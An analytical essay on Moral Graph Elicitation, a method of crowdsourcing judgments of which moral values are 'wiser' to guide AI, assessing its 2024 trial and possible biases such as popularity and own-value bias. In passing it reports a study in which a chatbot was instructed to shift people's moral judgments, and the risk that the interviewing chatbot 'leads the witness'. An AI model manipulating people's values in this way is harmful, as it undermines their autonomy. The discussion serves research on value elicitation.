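# Telling wisdom from popularity when crowds judge moral values

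## How crowds are asked which value is wiser

Companies that train AI systems have to settle how those systems will answer moral questions. When someone asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion, somebody's view of what matters in that decision shapes the reply. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to draw that view from the public as well as from company staff. OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of doing this through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI.

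One of the ten teams asked participants whether a person who used to choose by one moral value, and now chooses by another, has become wiser. Each answer is a wisdom judgment. Enough of these judgments form a kind of map, with arrows running from values that people outgrow to values they grow into, and a developer could train a model on the values where the arrows end up. The more obvious method is to collect statements about how the system should behave and let people vote on them.

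Most raters may call a value wiser because it is wiser, but they may also do so because it is widespread, because they already hold it, because they tend to say yes to questions, or because someone wrote a good case for it. A vote count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. To tell them apart, one has to know what the raters saw and what question they answered.

### From a slogan to a values card

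Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman call the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Klingefjord and Edelman belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind the project. Lowe did most of his work on it as a researcher at OpenAI.

A participant starts with a divisive message that a user might send to ChatGPT and says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People usually answer with goals, rules or slogans, such as "Abortion is murder", rather than values, so a chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, interviews them. It usually begins by asking what the person pays attention to when making such choices. If the person has stated a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. It can also ask for an episode from the person's own life. If none comes to mind, it can ask the person to name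 someone they admire and say what that role model would pay attention to.

The emphasis on attention comes from a theory of values that draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor. It defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. The example given is a person picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend, who will want a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Only the wish for intimacy counts as part of a value, because it reveals something the person cherishes and the need for the restaurant to be open does not.

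Once the chatbot has gathered enough such criteria, the software writes them up as a values card with a title, a short summary, and a list of what a person attends to when choosing. The list is meant to define the value. In a talk also titled *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told his audience that they could ignore the title and description. His example was honesty. One honest person attends to the limits of the evidence behind a claim, another to how a listener might misread the words, and a third to how saying the words feels in the body. Each of these becomes a separate card, whereas a vote for "honesty" would have combined them.

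The paper prints one interview in full. The participant, answering the abortion question, opened with "Do what Jesus would want you to do." Asked for a personal story, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have chosen an abortion, and said that her faith had matured since. The chatbot offered her a card called Religious Adherence, under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She liked the card for Christians, but said three times that she could not agree to encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in what she regarded as a false religion. The interview ends with the card unchanged, so the value that went into the pool was milder than her opening slogan and left out her reservation about other religions. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 design document from the Meaning Alignment Institute, had warned of a similar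 problem it called "leading the witness", in which the language model might give people cards that do not represent their real position.

### Merging duplicates

Two people can describe the same value in different words, so the software keeps a pool of standard cards, which starts empty, and checks each newly drafted card against it before the participant sees anything. It first finds similar cards by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then judges whether any of those cards describes the same value. As written, the test is strict. People following either card's list must attend to exactly the same things, and each card's author must feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. The two cards should also be about equally detailed, and both authors should regard any remaining difference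 as an oversight to correct.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants later felt well represented by the merged card.

How common a value appears depends partly on how readily the software merges cards, because a looser test for merging would produce fewer, more popular cards. The trial ended with 85 cards for 500 people, or about six people per card.

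Participants also look over six cards and mark the ones it would be wise to apply in their chosen scenario. The software takes the dozen cards with the most votes per showing and the dozen newest, then shows the six closest to the participant's own value. Cards that had already done well therefore had more chances to win votes. People chose cards written for their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different one 38.3% of the time. The authors take this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are worded so agreeably that people approve of them whatever the scenario.

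### The story, the vote and the edge

The arrows in the graph come from the last task, not from those selections. In that task, raters assess a transition, which is a move from one value to another that GPT-4 has turned into a short story.

One of the trial's scenarios concerns a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Two of the resulting value cards were Inspiring Discipline and Igniting Curiosity. The first lists examples and role models of discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that follows. The second lists signs of genuine interest, moments when someone's eyes light up, and openings to guide them towards their passions. The software picked these two as a plausible pair for the context "When motivation is an issue". GPT-4 then answered a fixed set of questions about moving from the first value to the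 second. It said that both were really about achievement and personal growth, and that the move showed that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. It also explained how items on the old list changed, for instance from strategies for instilling discipline to guiding people towards what they love. It used these answers to write a first-person story by someone who had made the move and was glad of it.

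The rater sees the story and the two cards, then answers yes, no, or not sure to whether the person became wiser. Raters are deliberately not asked which value they like more. The software selects three stories for each rater, based on how close they are to the rater's own value. When a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the software draws an edge, an arrow from the old value to the new one that applies only in that context. The finished network of values and edges is the moral graph.

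Participants agreed on an edge from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity, but on none between Igniting Curiosity and a card about fostering a healthy family environment. In the authors' view, discipline and curiosity serve the same underlying good, and curiosity serves it better. A parent who turned from curiosity to family life would have decided that something else mattered, which the authors call a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom.

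An earlier account of the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* from October 2023, describes the vote differently. In that account, raters could call the move an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a change to an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure. The rule for drawing an edge was also stricter than a majority vote. The team discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely scattered. Of the 71 candidate edges with enough votes, it dropped 2 because raters disagreed about the direction.

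The difference matters because a plain "no" can mean either that the person in the story became less wise or that nothing much happened, and those are different judgments of the new value. The counts also differ, with 100 edges in the 2024 paper and 71 candidates in the earlier report. A looser rule for admitting edges might explain the higher count.

### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" as follows. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. This can happen because A clarifies what was really important about B, an idea from Taylor, or because A balances B adequately against other important values, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, a person torn between honesty and tact might arrive at a value that shows when each should come first,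 and would then no longer need either as a separate rule.

This definition requires only that moving from one value to another can be an improvement by the standards of the person who makes the move. It is attractive because it needs no foundational moral theory, so nobody has to establish that happiness is the only good or derive duties from pure reason.

The definition of a wiser value concerns a person who has learned to live by the new value and found the old one unnecessary, but the rater has only read a paragraph about a fictional person to whom this happened. Raters are also free to use "wiser" in a different sense from the authors. The authors wrote their prompts so that the stories would imply their sense, but they concede that this is "no guarantee". In the October 2023 report, "wiser" is openly a proxy for "more comprehensive". A parent could apply the definition faithfully and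 still vote against Igniting Curiosity, reasoning that some homework is dull, curiosity will not get it done, and the child still needs discipline. Another parent could vote yes because curiosity sounds nicer. The tally would count both votes equally, even though the first parent reasoned better.

### Why not simply vote on values?

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons for not putting values to a vote, though a vote would be simpler. First, values depend on context. What suits a single person in a city may not suit a family of twelve, and a tally or an average loses the information about which value works where. Second, people's values improve over time, as they meet new situations and notice what they had missed. A method that picks the most popular value settles for what the paper calls "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge," and cuts off that learning.

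They have the same complaint about "bridging" methods, which promote statements that win support across opposed groups. They mainly criticize Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project that gathered principles for a chatbot through Pol.is, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's. The project surfaced statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Hardly anyone objects to these, but they give a model very little guidance.

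The design also reflected an expectation, stated in the institute's August 2023 document, that minority values would often turn out wiser than majority ones, because some people know situations that others have never faced. The document gives the example of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner. Few people would think of that doctor's value unprompted, but many might recognise it as better than their own after reading the card. It would lose to more common values in a direct vote, but a question about transitions might bring it up, provided that people can recognise wisdom they don't have themselves.

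The method still relies on majority votes, but raters vote on the links between values rather than on the values themselves. The graph links two values if most raters asked whether one is wiser than the other say yes, and the PageRank algorithm then turns these links into a ranking. The ranking can improve on popular opinion only if raters actually judge wisdom, because answers to an easier question would make it another measure of popularity.

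### The 2024 trial

The evidence for the method comes from one study, the 2024 trial, which was published that year and had finished its fieldwork by October 2023. The team recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and matched the sample to the national population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose among three contentious prompts. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from the parent of the boy who would not do his homework, and one asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

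Ninety-seven per cent of participants got as far as a values card. The median participant took 15 minutes, including the interview, which left little time to weigh three stories. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 edges, with one small cycle (a set of edges that leads back to where it started). The team left out a recommendation in about 4% of cases because participants could not agree. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, a figure that Klingefjord and colleagues rely on heavily.

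Five hundred people judging three stories each produce at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of 100 edges. The actual average is lower because some votes went to pairs that never became edges. A bare majority of 15 is eight people. Many edges may have had much larger majorities, as the few disputes over direction in the October 2023 report suggest. But that would still be agreement among a dozen or so readers of the same story, not among 500 Americans.

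The October 2023 report proposed a graph covering 100 cases instead of three, with participants from around the world, and estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. The 2024 paper says that fine-tuning a model on "a new, larger moral graph" was already under way. An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. "Synthetic" presumably means that a language model supplies the values and comparisons that people supplied before. In *Wise AI*, a page seeking money for that step, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper. His closing note reports only that the rest of the funding came from other sources, and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

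The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model, in 2024. The team trained it on synthetic conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions, using a chain of prompts to work out what a wise reply to each question should attend to. The training procedure described on the model's page does not use wisdom judgments from human raters, and according to the page, no paper accompanies the model.

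The group's interests then widened. The Meaning Alignment Institute has since posted about the integrity of AI models, a design for markets after human-level AI, and a research programme on aligning institutions together with AI. In the programme's main statement, the December 2025 paper *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues argue for "thick" models of value. They argue that a ranking of preferences cannot show whether a choice came from conviction, habit or addiction, and that an instruction such as "be helpful" does not settle what counts as help. A thick model restricts what may count as a value. It might require that the value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, or that it demonstrably improve on another value. Their worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, but they report only the results of the 2024 trial and list as an open question whether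 the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations. In *Model Integrity and Character*, a February 2026 post for the institute, Klingefjord applies the same argument to the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes the character of its model Claude, but also reports no new votes. The evidence that crowds can recognise wiser values in this way still comes from the 500 Americans of 2023.

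### Rival explanations of a "wiser" vote

Suppose most raters say that the person who moved from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity became wiser. If they were responding to wisdom, they should reject the reversed transition, in which someone gives up curiosity for discipline. Their verdict should not depend on how many people hold either value, and raters who themselves favour discipline should often agree with it. A plain telling of the story should also win about as much agreement as a moving one. Four other explanations could account for the same majority, but they imply different results on these points.

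The commonness effect is the tendency to judge something morally better because many people do it or believe it. If raters were subject to it, their support for the move would fall when they learned that few parents favour curiosity, even though nothing about curiosity had changed. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports a direct test of this kind of influence. Participants gave a verdict on a real-life dilemma, saw how divided or how certain a group had been about it, and then gave their verdict again. The 2024 trial had no such comparison. Raters saw two cards and a story, so any pull towards the common value would have come from their own guesses about what most people think.

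Raters may also judge a value wiser because they already hold it. If they have this own-value bias, people who came in favouring curiosity should approve the move much more often than people who came in favouring discipline. The bias is hard to dismiss because the trial's method of choosing stories steered raters towards transitions near their own values.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to morals, is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to answer yes whatever the question says. In this task, a yes always meant that the person in the story had become wiser. If acquiescence produced the majority, most raters would also say yes to the reversed transition, and so judge each of the two values wiser than the other.

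The last explanation is persuasive presentation. GPT-4 wrote every story to make the move look like a plausible gain, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed to push each of 53 participants towards a more lenient or a stricter moral judgment, away from the side of the scale where they had started. Their views shifted, and the changes lasted. If votes follow the quality of the writing, an equally good story in favour of discipline would win a majority for discipline. Acquiescence also predicts a yes in both directions, but a dull and badly argued story would distinguish the two explanations, because people who habitually say yes would still approve the move and people who had been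 responding to the writing would not.

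## Do people judge a value better because it is common?

Psychologists have mostly tested the commonness effect on behaviour. They vary how many people appear to do something and ask participants how moral it is.

### Common and rare behaviour

Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments on this question. Participants watched a public goods game, in which each player receives money and decides how much to keep and how much to invest for the whole group's benefit. They judged the players' choices after every round, according to *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), published by the researchers' own university, Karolinska Institutet. Participants thought generosity more moral than selfishness, but they rated either behaviour as more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players behaved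 that way. The frequency of selfishness also affected whether participants would spend their own money to punish it.

Commonness may have changed the act itself here, because a player who keeps everything exploits the others only if they invest. *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (2010), an earlier survey experiment, reports that people's judgments of a free rider depend strongly on what others do. Participants who forgave common selfishness may therefore have been reasoning about fairness. Fairness explains judgments of generosity less well, since a lone giver sacrifices more than one giver among many and should be judged more favorably.

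*Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* describes three newer experiments, with 905 participants, that remove some of this doubt. The researchers varied how common an action was separately from how unequal its outcome was. People judged the same gap in payoffs less harshly when it came from a common action than from a rare one.

In *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used the implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words when two ideas share a response key, and found a strong association between "common" and "moral". In follow-up experiments, participants inferred what people ought to do from what people do, and the reverse, and mixed the two up when recalling them. Telling participants the frequency of a behaviour also influenced their own moral judgments, which the association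 alone would not establish.

### One's own verdict and other people's

The most detailed measurements come from *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024), which measured separately what participants thought was moral and what they believed other people thought. It reports six studies of 2,671 people recruited online. In the five main studies, participants rated behaviours such as talking in a library or stealing a colleague's lunch on 100-point scales. They then answered ten trivia questions, read that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing the behaviour, and rated it again.

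The table gives the average change across those five studies in standard deviations, so 0.81 is a large shift and 0.08 a very small one.

| What participants rated | Change after reading that 80% do it | Change after reading that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| How far other people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
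| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Participants who read that most colleagues steal lunches concluded that stealing was more accepted than they had thought, but not that it was more moral. This matters for moral graphs because raters judging wisdom give their own verdict, which is the kind of judgment that hardly changed.

The averages hide some changes in participants' ratings. For conventions and questions of fairness, participants raised their own moral ratings after reading the 80% figure and lowered them after reading the 20% figure. For harmful acts and matters of taste, they lowered their ratings whichever figure they read. The changes in the 80% and 20% groups differed by 1.4 to 6.2 points out of 100, depending on the study, and the difference was largest in the one study that used only conventions and fairness. The public goods game is also about fair shares,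 which may partly explain why Lindström and colleagues found a clearer effect.

The design may also have discouraged people from changing their moral ratings. Deutchman and colleagues asked participants to rate the same real behaviours twice in one sitting. Many participants had already made up their minds about these behaviours, and anyone who wanted to look consistent had a reason to repeat their first rating. The averages also cover only behaviours that people view negatively, because ratings of good behaviours started too near the top of the scale to rise much.

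Survey data show a similar association outside the laboratory. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021), in *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, analysed answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries who took part in the European Values Study. Respondents rated how frequent and how justified they thought eight questionable behaviours were, including cheating on taxes and casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more common than other respondents did tended to find it more justified. Individuals also tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought were more common than about the rest. The association was somewhat stronger among less religious people. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that religious people can take their moral judgments from religious authorities. The data can't show what causes the association, however.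 Someone who sees nothing wrong with casual sex may have friends who agree, and so overestimate how common it is.

### Conformity, familiarity and evidence

A rater can get from "common" to "good" in several ways, and they don't all spoil the vote.

One explanation is conformity, or siding with the majority because it is the majority. Lindström and colleagues could explain their participants' ratings with social impact theory, a formal model of conformity in which pressure grows with the number of people exerting it.

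Familiarity is another possible explanation. People take in things more easily when they have seen them often, and may mistake that ease for a sign that the thing is right. Lindström and colleagues found that participants judged common behaviours faster than rare ones, which fits this explanation but also fits conformity. An experiment could separate the two. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants thought a behaviour was more prevalent when many different individuals performed it, which suggests that they were counting people rather than occurrences. Showing raters one person's value repeatedly should therefore make it familiar without making it seem popular.

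A rater may also treat popularity as evidence. If many parents have tried both discipline and curiosity and settled on curiosity, they may have noticed something the rater missed.

Conformity and familiarity bias judgments of wisdom because they would help a foolish value as readily as a wise one. Treating popularity as evidence is different, because popularity can be a sign of wisdom if people reached their views separately. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of recognising the wiser of two values, and nobody influences anybody else. Each extra person who favours a value then multiplies the odds that it is the wiser one by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A lead of eight people gives odds of 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 to 1. But if those eight people all took their view from the same parenting book, they count as one opinion, and the odds are back to 1.5 to 1.

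*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* contains a related argument. People judge a behaviour partly by its effects and partly by learning from others what is appropriate, but somebody has to examine the effects first. A majority's view is therefore better evidence when more of its members have examined the effects themselves. In a sample of Americans who share much of the same news, schooling and entertainment, those members may be far fewer than the majority as a whole. A rater who defers to the crowd, even sensibly, adds no new information.

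Seen this way, the biggest shifts that Deutchman and colleagues measured look like reasonable inferences. If 80% of people in a scene do something, that is decent evidence that they approve of it, but much weaker evidence that they are right to approve.

### From behaviours to values

All these studies concern things people do. No participant compared two values or judged whether a person had become wiser, so applying the results to a moral graph is an inference. There are reasons to think the effect might be smaller there, or even reversed.

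Law, Wu and Capozzoli ran five studies and a supplementary one with 2,562 Americans in nationally representative samples. Participants judged disapproved behaviours less harshly when they were common, but judged approved behaviours more moral when they were rare. The pattern held when the researchers changed the norms around the same act. Lindström and colleagues found the opposite for generosity, which their participants rated higher when it was common. Deutchman and colleagues got mixed results for good behaviours. Most were rated higher when participants read that they were common and lower when they read that they were rare, but ratings of some, especially those to do with fairness, fell in both cases. Values cards describe things most people admire, so if people judge them like the approved acts in Law and colleagues' studies, a rare value could win extra votes because it seems special.

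Raters also judge wisdom by comparing two values, so the effect should cancel out if they think both are about equally common. In the 2024 trial, raters could only guess how common each value was, and it is harder to guess how many parents watch for signs of genuine curiosity than how many people cheat on their taxes. Unless raters form strong impressions of how common a value is from a card's title alone, commonness probably changed few votes in that trial.

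### Testing for the effect in a moral graph

Researchers can test this directly by putting popularity labels on transitions. Every rater would see the same move, say from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity, with the same cards and the same story. One group would also read that most participants choose by Igniting Curiosity, another would read that few do, and a third would see no label. If the researchers assign raters to these groups at random, a reliable difference in the share of "wiser" votes must come from the label. Comparing each labeled group with the unlabeled one would show whether popularity raises that share or unpopularity lowers it.

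The labels "most Americans" and "most people in this study" might produce different results. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, found that people thought health behaviours were more moral when those behaviours were common in their own racial group, and that commonness in another group had a significantly weaker effect. Researchers should also ask raters afterwards how common they think the value is, because if nobody believed the label, the results would not show whether commonness affects judgement.

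The experiment might need to be large. A shift of 0.08 standard deviations, like the one in participants' own moral ratings after they read the 20% figure, would move an evenly split vote by about three percentage points. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 votes per group for an 80% chance of detecting that shift, whereas the whole 2024 trial produced at most 1,500. They would need only about 350 per group to detect a larger shift, from 60% to 70%.

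A shift in votes would not show whether raters were conforming or weighing evidence. To test this, researchers could tell some raters that the value's supporters each came to it through their own experience, and tell others that the supporters all got it from the same popular book. Raters who treat popularity as evidence should give the independent supporters more weight, while raters who follow the majority should respond the same way to both descriptions.

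Labels can show that popularity is able to sway raters, but not that it did so in a trial without labels. For that there is a weaker test, which uses the votes a trial has already collected. It is a regression, a statistical estimate of how one quantity changes with another when the rest stay fixed. For a move from value A to value B, it could take this form:

log-odds of a "wiser" vote = a + b × log(number who voiced B ÷ number who voiced A) + controls

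The counts come from the interviews, where participants state a value before they see anyone else's. If b is zero, the votes don't depend on how often people voiced a value. If b is 1, a value that twice as many people voiced has twice the odds of winning the vote. The data must include the pairs that never became edges, because leaving them out would discard many of the "no" votes.

A positive b would not prove that raters were biased. If one value is wiser, more people may have arrived at it on their own and more raters may recognise it as wiser, without either causing the other. The counts also depend on how readily the software merges similar cards. They measure how common a value is in the sample, not how common raters believe it is, and people often misjudge how common a value is.

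Klingefjord and colleagues report neither test for their moral graph, and Edelman and colleagues don't add one in their 2025 account of the method. The regression would need only the existing records of who voiced which card and how each rater voted. Klingefjord and colleagues have already counted some of this. Of the 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, 22% led to the same card, Informed Autonomy.

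The regression would also have to control for each rater's own card. When many participants express a value, many raters hold it too, so a preference for one's own value would look the same as a preference for common values.

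## Judging a move away from one's own value

A parent tells the chatbot that discipline matters most to her. A few minutes later, she reads about someone who gave up discipline for curiosity. If she calls that person wiser, she concedes that someone has improved on her own value. Own-value bias would have led her to deny this, so her answer looks like evidence that she judged the move on its merits. For the same reason, people find testimony more believable when it hurts the witness's own case.

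Approving a move away from one's own value is good evidence against own-value bias, but not against other explanations, such as politeness. Suppose a move away from discipline really is a gain in wisdom, and impartial raters approve such gains 70% of the time whatever value they hold. Biased raters approve a move 90% of the time if it leads to their own value and 20% of the time if it leads away. If a rater who holds discipline approves this move, the odds that she is impartial rather than biased are multiplied by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. But some raters may just be polite and approve 90% of the stories they read. The same approval multiplies the odds that she is impartial rather than polite by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.8, which slightly favors politeness.

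### What the 89% agreed to

Many participants in the trial with 500 Americans seem to have made such concessions. In their section on legitimacy, Klingefjord and colleagues report that they showed each participant their own value beside two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position.

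An appendix to the same paper refers back to that section but describes the question differently. According to the appendix, people who had articulated a "less wise" value were asked whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and 89% did. If that was the question, most people with a losing value conceded that another was better, but if the question was about a fair position, they may have conceded much less.

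Someone can believe that her value is the wisest of the three and still call its position fair, because the count was honest or because her card beat one of the others. Similarly, losing candidates can accept election results without deciding that they would have been worse mayors. People whose cards came first had no card ranked above theirs to accept as wiser, so their agreement can't count as a concession.

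The neighbours were also similar to the participant's own value, because the software paired only values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. A parent who accepts that curiosity is wiser than discipline gives up little, because she can still want her son to achieve something.

The winning value, by contrast, may be several edges away. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote about PageRank, which assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, votes for C also count against A. They write that the fairness result supports this assumption for at least one "step". Faith-anchored Personal Growth, which stresses a person's conscience and their own relationship with their faith, won in the part of the graph that contained Religious Adherence. The woman who contributed Religious Adherence had objected to helping people follow other religions,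 so she might well have rejected the winning card. The appendix uses her as its example but does not give her answer.

Before answering, participants also learned how others had voted. Anyone inclined to defer to a majority would have called the result fair, whatever they thought of the three values.

The choice between the two descriptions matters because the paper bases a further argument on the stronger one. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that since participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than theirs, people or weaker AI systems might be able to check the moral reasoning of a much more capable system. Participants' agreement that a card's position is fair gives little support to that idea.

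### Testing both directions

To measure own-value bias, researchers need three groups of raters: people who hold discipline as a value, people who hold curiosity, and people who hold neither. Each group judges the move from discipline to curiosity and the reverse, with no rater seeing anyone else's votes. Ideally, each rater would see only one direction, since someone who had just approved a move might reject its reverse merely to be consistent.

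Own-value bias is the percentage of "wiser" votes for moves toward a rater's own value minus the percentage for moves away from it, averaged over the two groups of value holders. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Raters | Discipline to curiosity | Curiosity to discipline | Toward minus away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold discipline | 65% (away) | 55% (toward) | −10 points |
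| Hold curiosity | 85% (toward) | 35% (away) | +50 points |
| Hold neither | 75% | 45% | – |

The bias is 20 points, the average of −10 and +50. Looking at only one group of holders would have given the wrong answer, because raters who hold neither value favour the move to curiosity by 30 points. The discipline holders seem biased against their own value only because they also see some merit in curiosity. That preference hides their bias and exaggerates the curiosity holders' bias, but it cancels out in the average. Compared with raters who hold neither value, holders here are 10 points more generous to moves toward their own value and 10 points harsher on moves away from it, which together make up the 20 points.

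Suppose researchers had only the top left cell, in which 65% of discipline holders say that a person who abandoned discipline became wiser. They couldn't tell whether the discipline holders were judging fairly, because the cell would look the same if all three groups approved 65% of stories in both directions out of politeness, deference to the storyteller or a habit of saying yes. Own-value bias would then be zero even though nobody was judging wisdom. Politeness is a real possibility in the trial, where about 75% of participants said they had gained respect for the others taking part. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, one wrote of being "honored to be part of this process".

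Weak attachment is harder to rule out, because it looks the same as impartiality even in the full table. A rater who doesn't care much about discipline will show no bias towards it, even if she is partial about things she does care about. Participants in the trial had put their values into words only minutes before judging the stories, with a chatbot drafting the card. In the October 2023 report, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, which suggests many had never put the value into words before. Researchers could ask people, before they read any story, how long they have lived by the value and what they have given up for it. If people with long-held values show no more bias than people with new ones, impartiality becomes the better explanation.

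The full design is feasible if researchers pool many pairs of values. If about six people rate each card, as in the trial, and each rater sees one direction, a pair yields about six votes on moves toward the rater's own value and six on moves away from it. Distinguishing 70% approval from 60% takes about 350 votes of each kind, or roughly 60 pairs.

Klingefjord and colleagues could also make a rough estimate from the votes they already have by comparing, for any story in the trial, raters who held the new value with raters who held the old one. The paper doesn't report this comparison. In the invented table, the difference is again 20 points (85% minus 65%). The comparison would mislead if one group said yes more often in general, or if the people who had arrived at curiosity understood better why it was wiser. The reversed transition guards against the first problem but not entirely against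 the second.

### How people judge strangers who change

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) used a similar design to study a different question in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. They asked people whether a change in a stranger's behaviour reflected the stranger's "true self", meaning the deepest and most essential part of that person. People were more likely to say it did when they considered the change morally good, and their own values influenced their answers.

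Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. In one, participants imagined someone who differed from them in almost every way and had changed in one respect. Four changes went in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious or from unpatriotic to patriotic. Four went in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to change.

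| Raters | Liberal changes | Conservative changes | Toward minus away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 | +1.22 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 | +1.06 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 | – |

By the same calculation as before, the bias is 1.14 points on the nine-point scale. Independents rated the two kinds of change almost equally. Compared with independents, conservatives rated conservative changes about a point higher and liberal changes barely lower. Liberals differed from independents mainly in rating conservative changes lower. A study that looked only at moves away from the rater's own side would therefore have missed most of the conservatives' bias.

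The effect was also much larger than in the original study of 201 people. The interaction between a rater's politics and the direction of the change accounted for 35% of the variation that other effects left unexplained, compared with 4% in 2014. Lee and Feldman had expected the original estimates to be too high, if anything. Part of the increase may come from letting people identify as independents, since the original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative. American politics may also have become more divided by 2022, when they collected their data.

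In their results, people with weaker political attachments also showed less bias towards their own side. People who called themselves somewhat liberal rated liberal changes 0.72 points higher than conservative ones, while the gap was 1.88 points for the extremely liberal. Among conservatives, the gap was 0.51 points for the somewhat conservative and 1.49 for the extremely conservative. If moral values work in the same way, people who had only just articulated a value would show little bias in its favour, and their fairness in the moral graph trial would be little evidence of how they would judge a challenge to a value they had lived by for years.

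The study differs from the ideal design in an important way, because its liberal and conservative changes were not reversals of each other. For example, nobody judged a person who went from egalitarian to sexist. One of the "liberal" changes was from greedy to generous, which many conservatives would welcome, and this may be why conservatives seemed so fair to the other side. Values cards raise the same problem, since most describe things that nearly everyone admires, and a move away from one's own card may not feel like a loss.

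Seeing someone's true self in a change is also different from thinking the change made them wiser. In the other study that Lee and Feldman repeated, participants' average true-self rating was 5.23 out of nine for changes for the worse and 6.81 for changes for the better, so they didn't see the true self only in changes they approved of. But the two judgments are similar in a moral graph, where a wiser value is supposed to clarify what was really important about the old one. GPT-4's narrator explains that discipline had been about achievement and growth all along. A reader who already favours curiosity will probably find that easier to believe than one who favours discipline.

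People also expect others to come to share their views. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans what they thought about nine topics and how they expected public opinion to change. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% predicted that more Americans would want easier access in 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to get. In another of their studies, with 602 people, 83% of Donald Trump's supporters and 23% of his detractors thought that support for him would rise within a year.

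A rater with this expectation will find it natural when someone in a story adopts her value, and may find it odd when someone abandons it. That could produce own-value bias without any conscious loyalty to the value. But people can predict a change without endorsing it. Presumably few of the 47% who expected the public to move away from their own position on abortion regarded this as progress.

One of the experiments suggests a way to reduce the bias. Rogers and colleagues asked 277 people which of two phone operating systems they preferred. Some then wrote why a sensible person might share their preference, and others wrote why one might prefer the rival. In the first group, 85% predicted that their own choice would be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% in the second. The first group also saw the choice more as a matter of objective fact. Asking which value is "wiser"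 implies a right answer, so it might encourage more bias than asking which one people like. Moral graph researchers could have raters write a sentence or two defending the other value before they vote. But everyone in the phone experiment defended one side or the other, so it can't show whether defending the rival reduced the bias or defending one's own choice increased it.

### Republicans, Democrats and third values

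The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report also describes "many instances" in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. For example, a Republican who favours discipline and a Democrat who favours family harmony might both think that curiosity improves on their own value. Bias towards one's own value would not lead to this agreement, and party loyalty is unlikely to explain it either.

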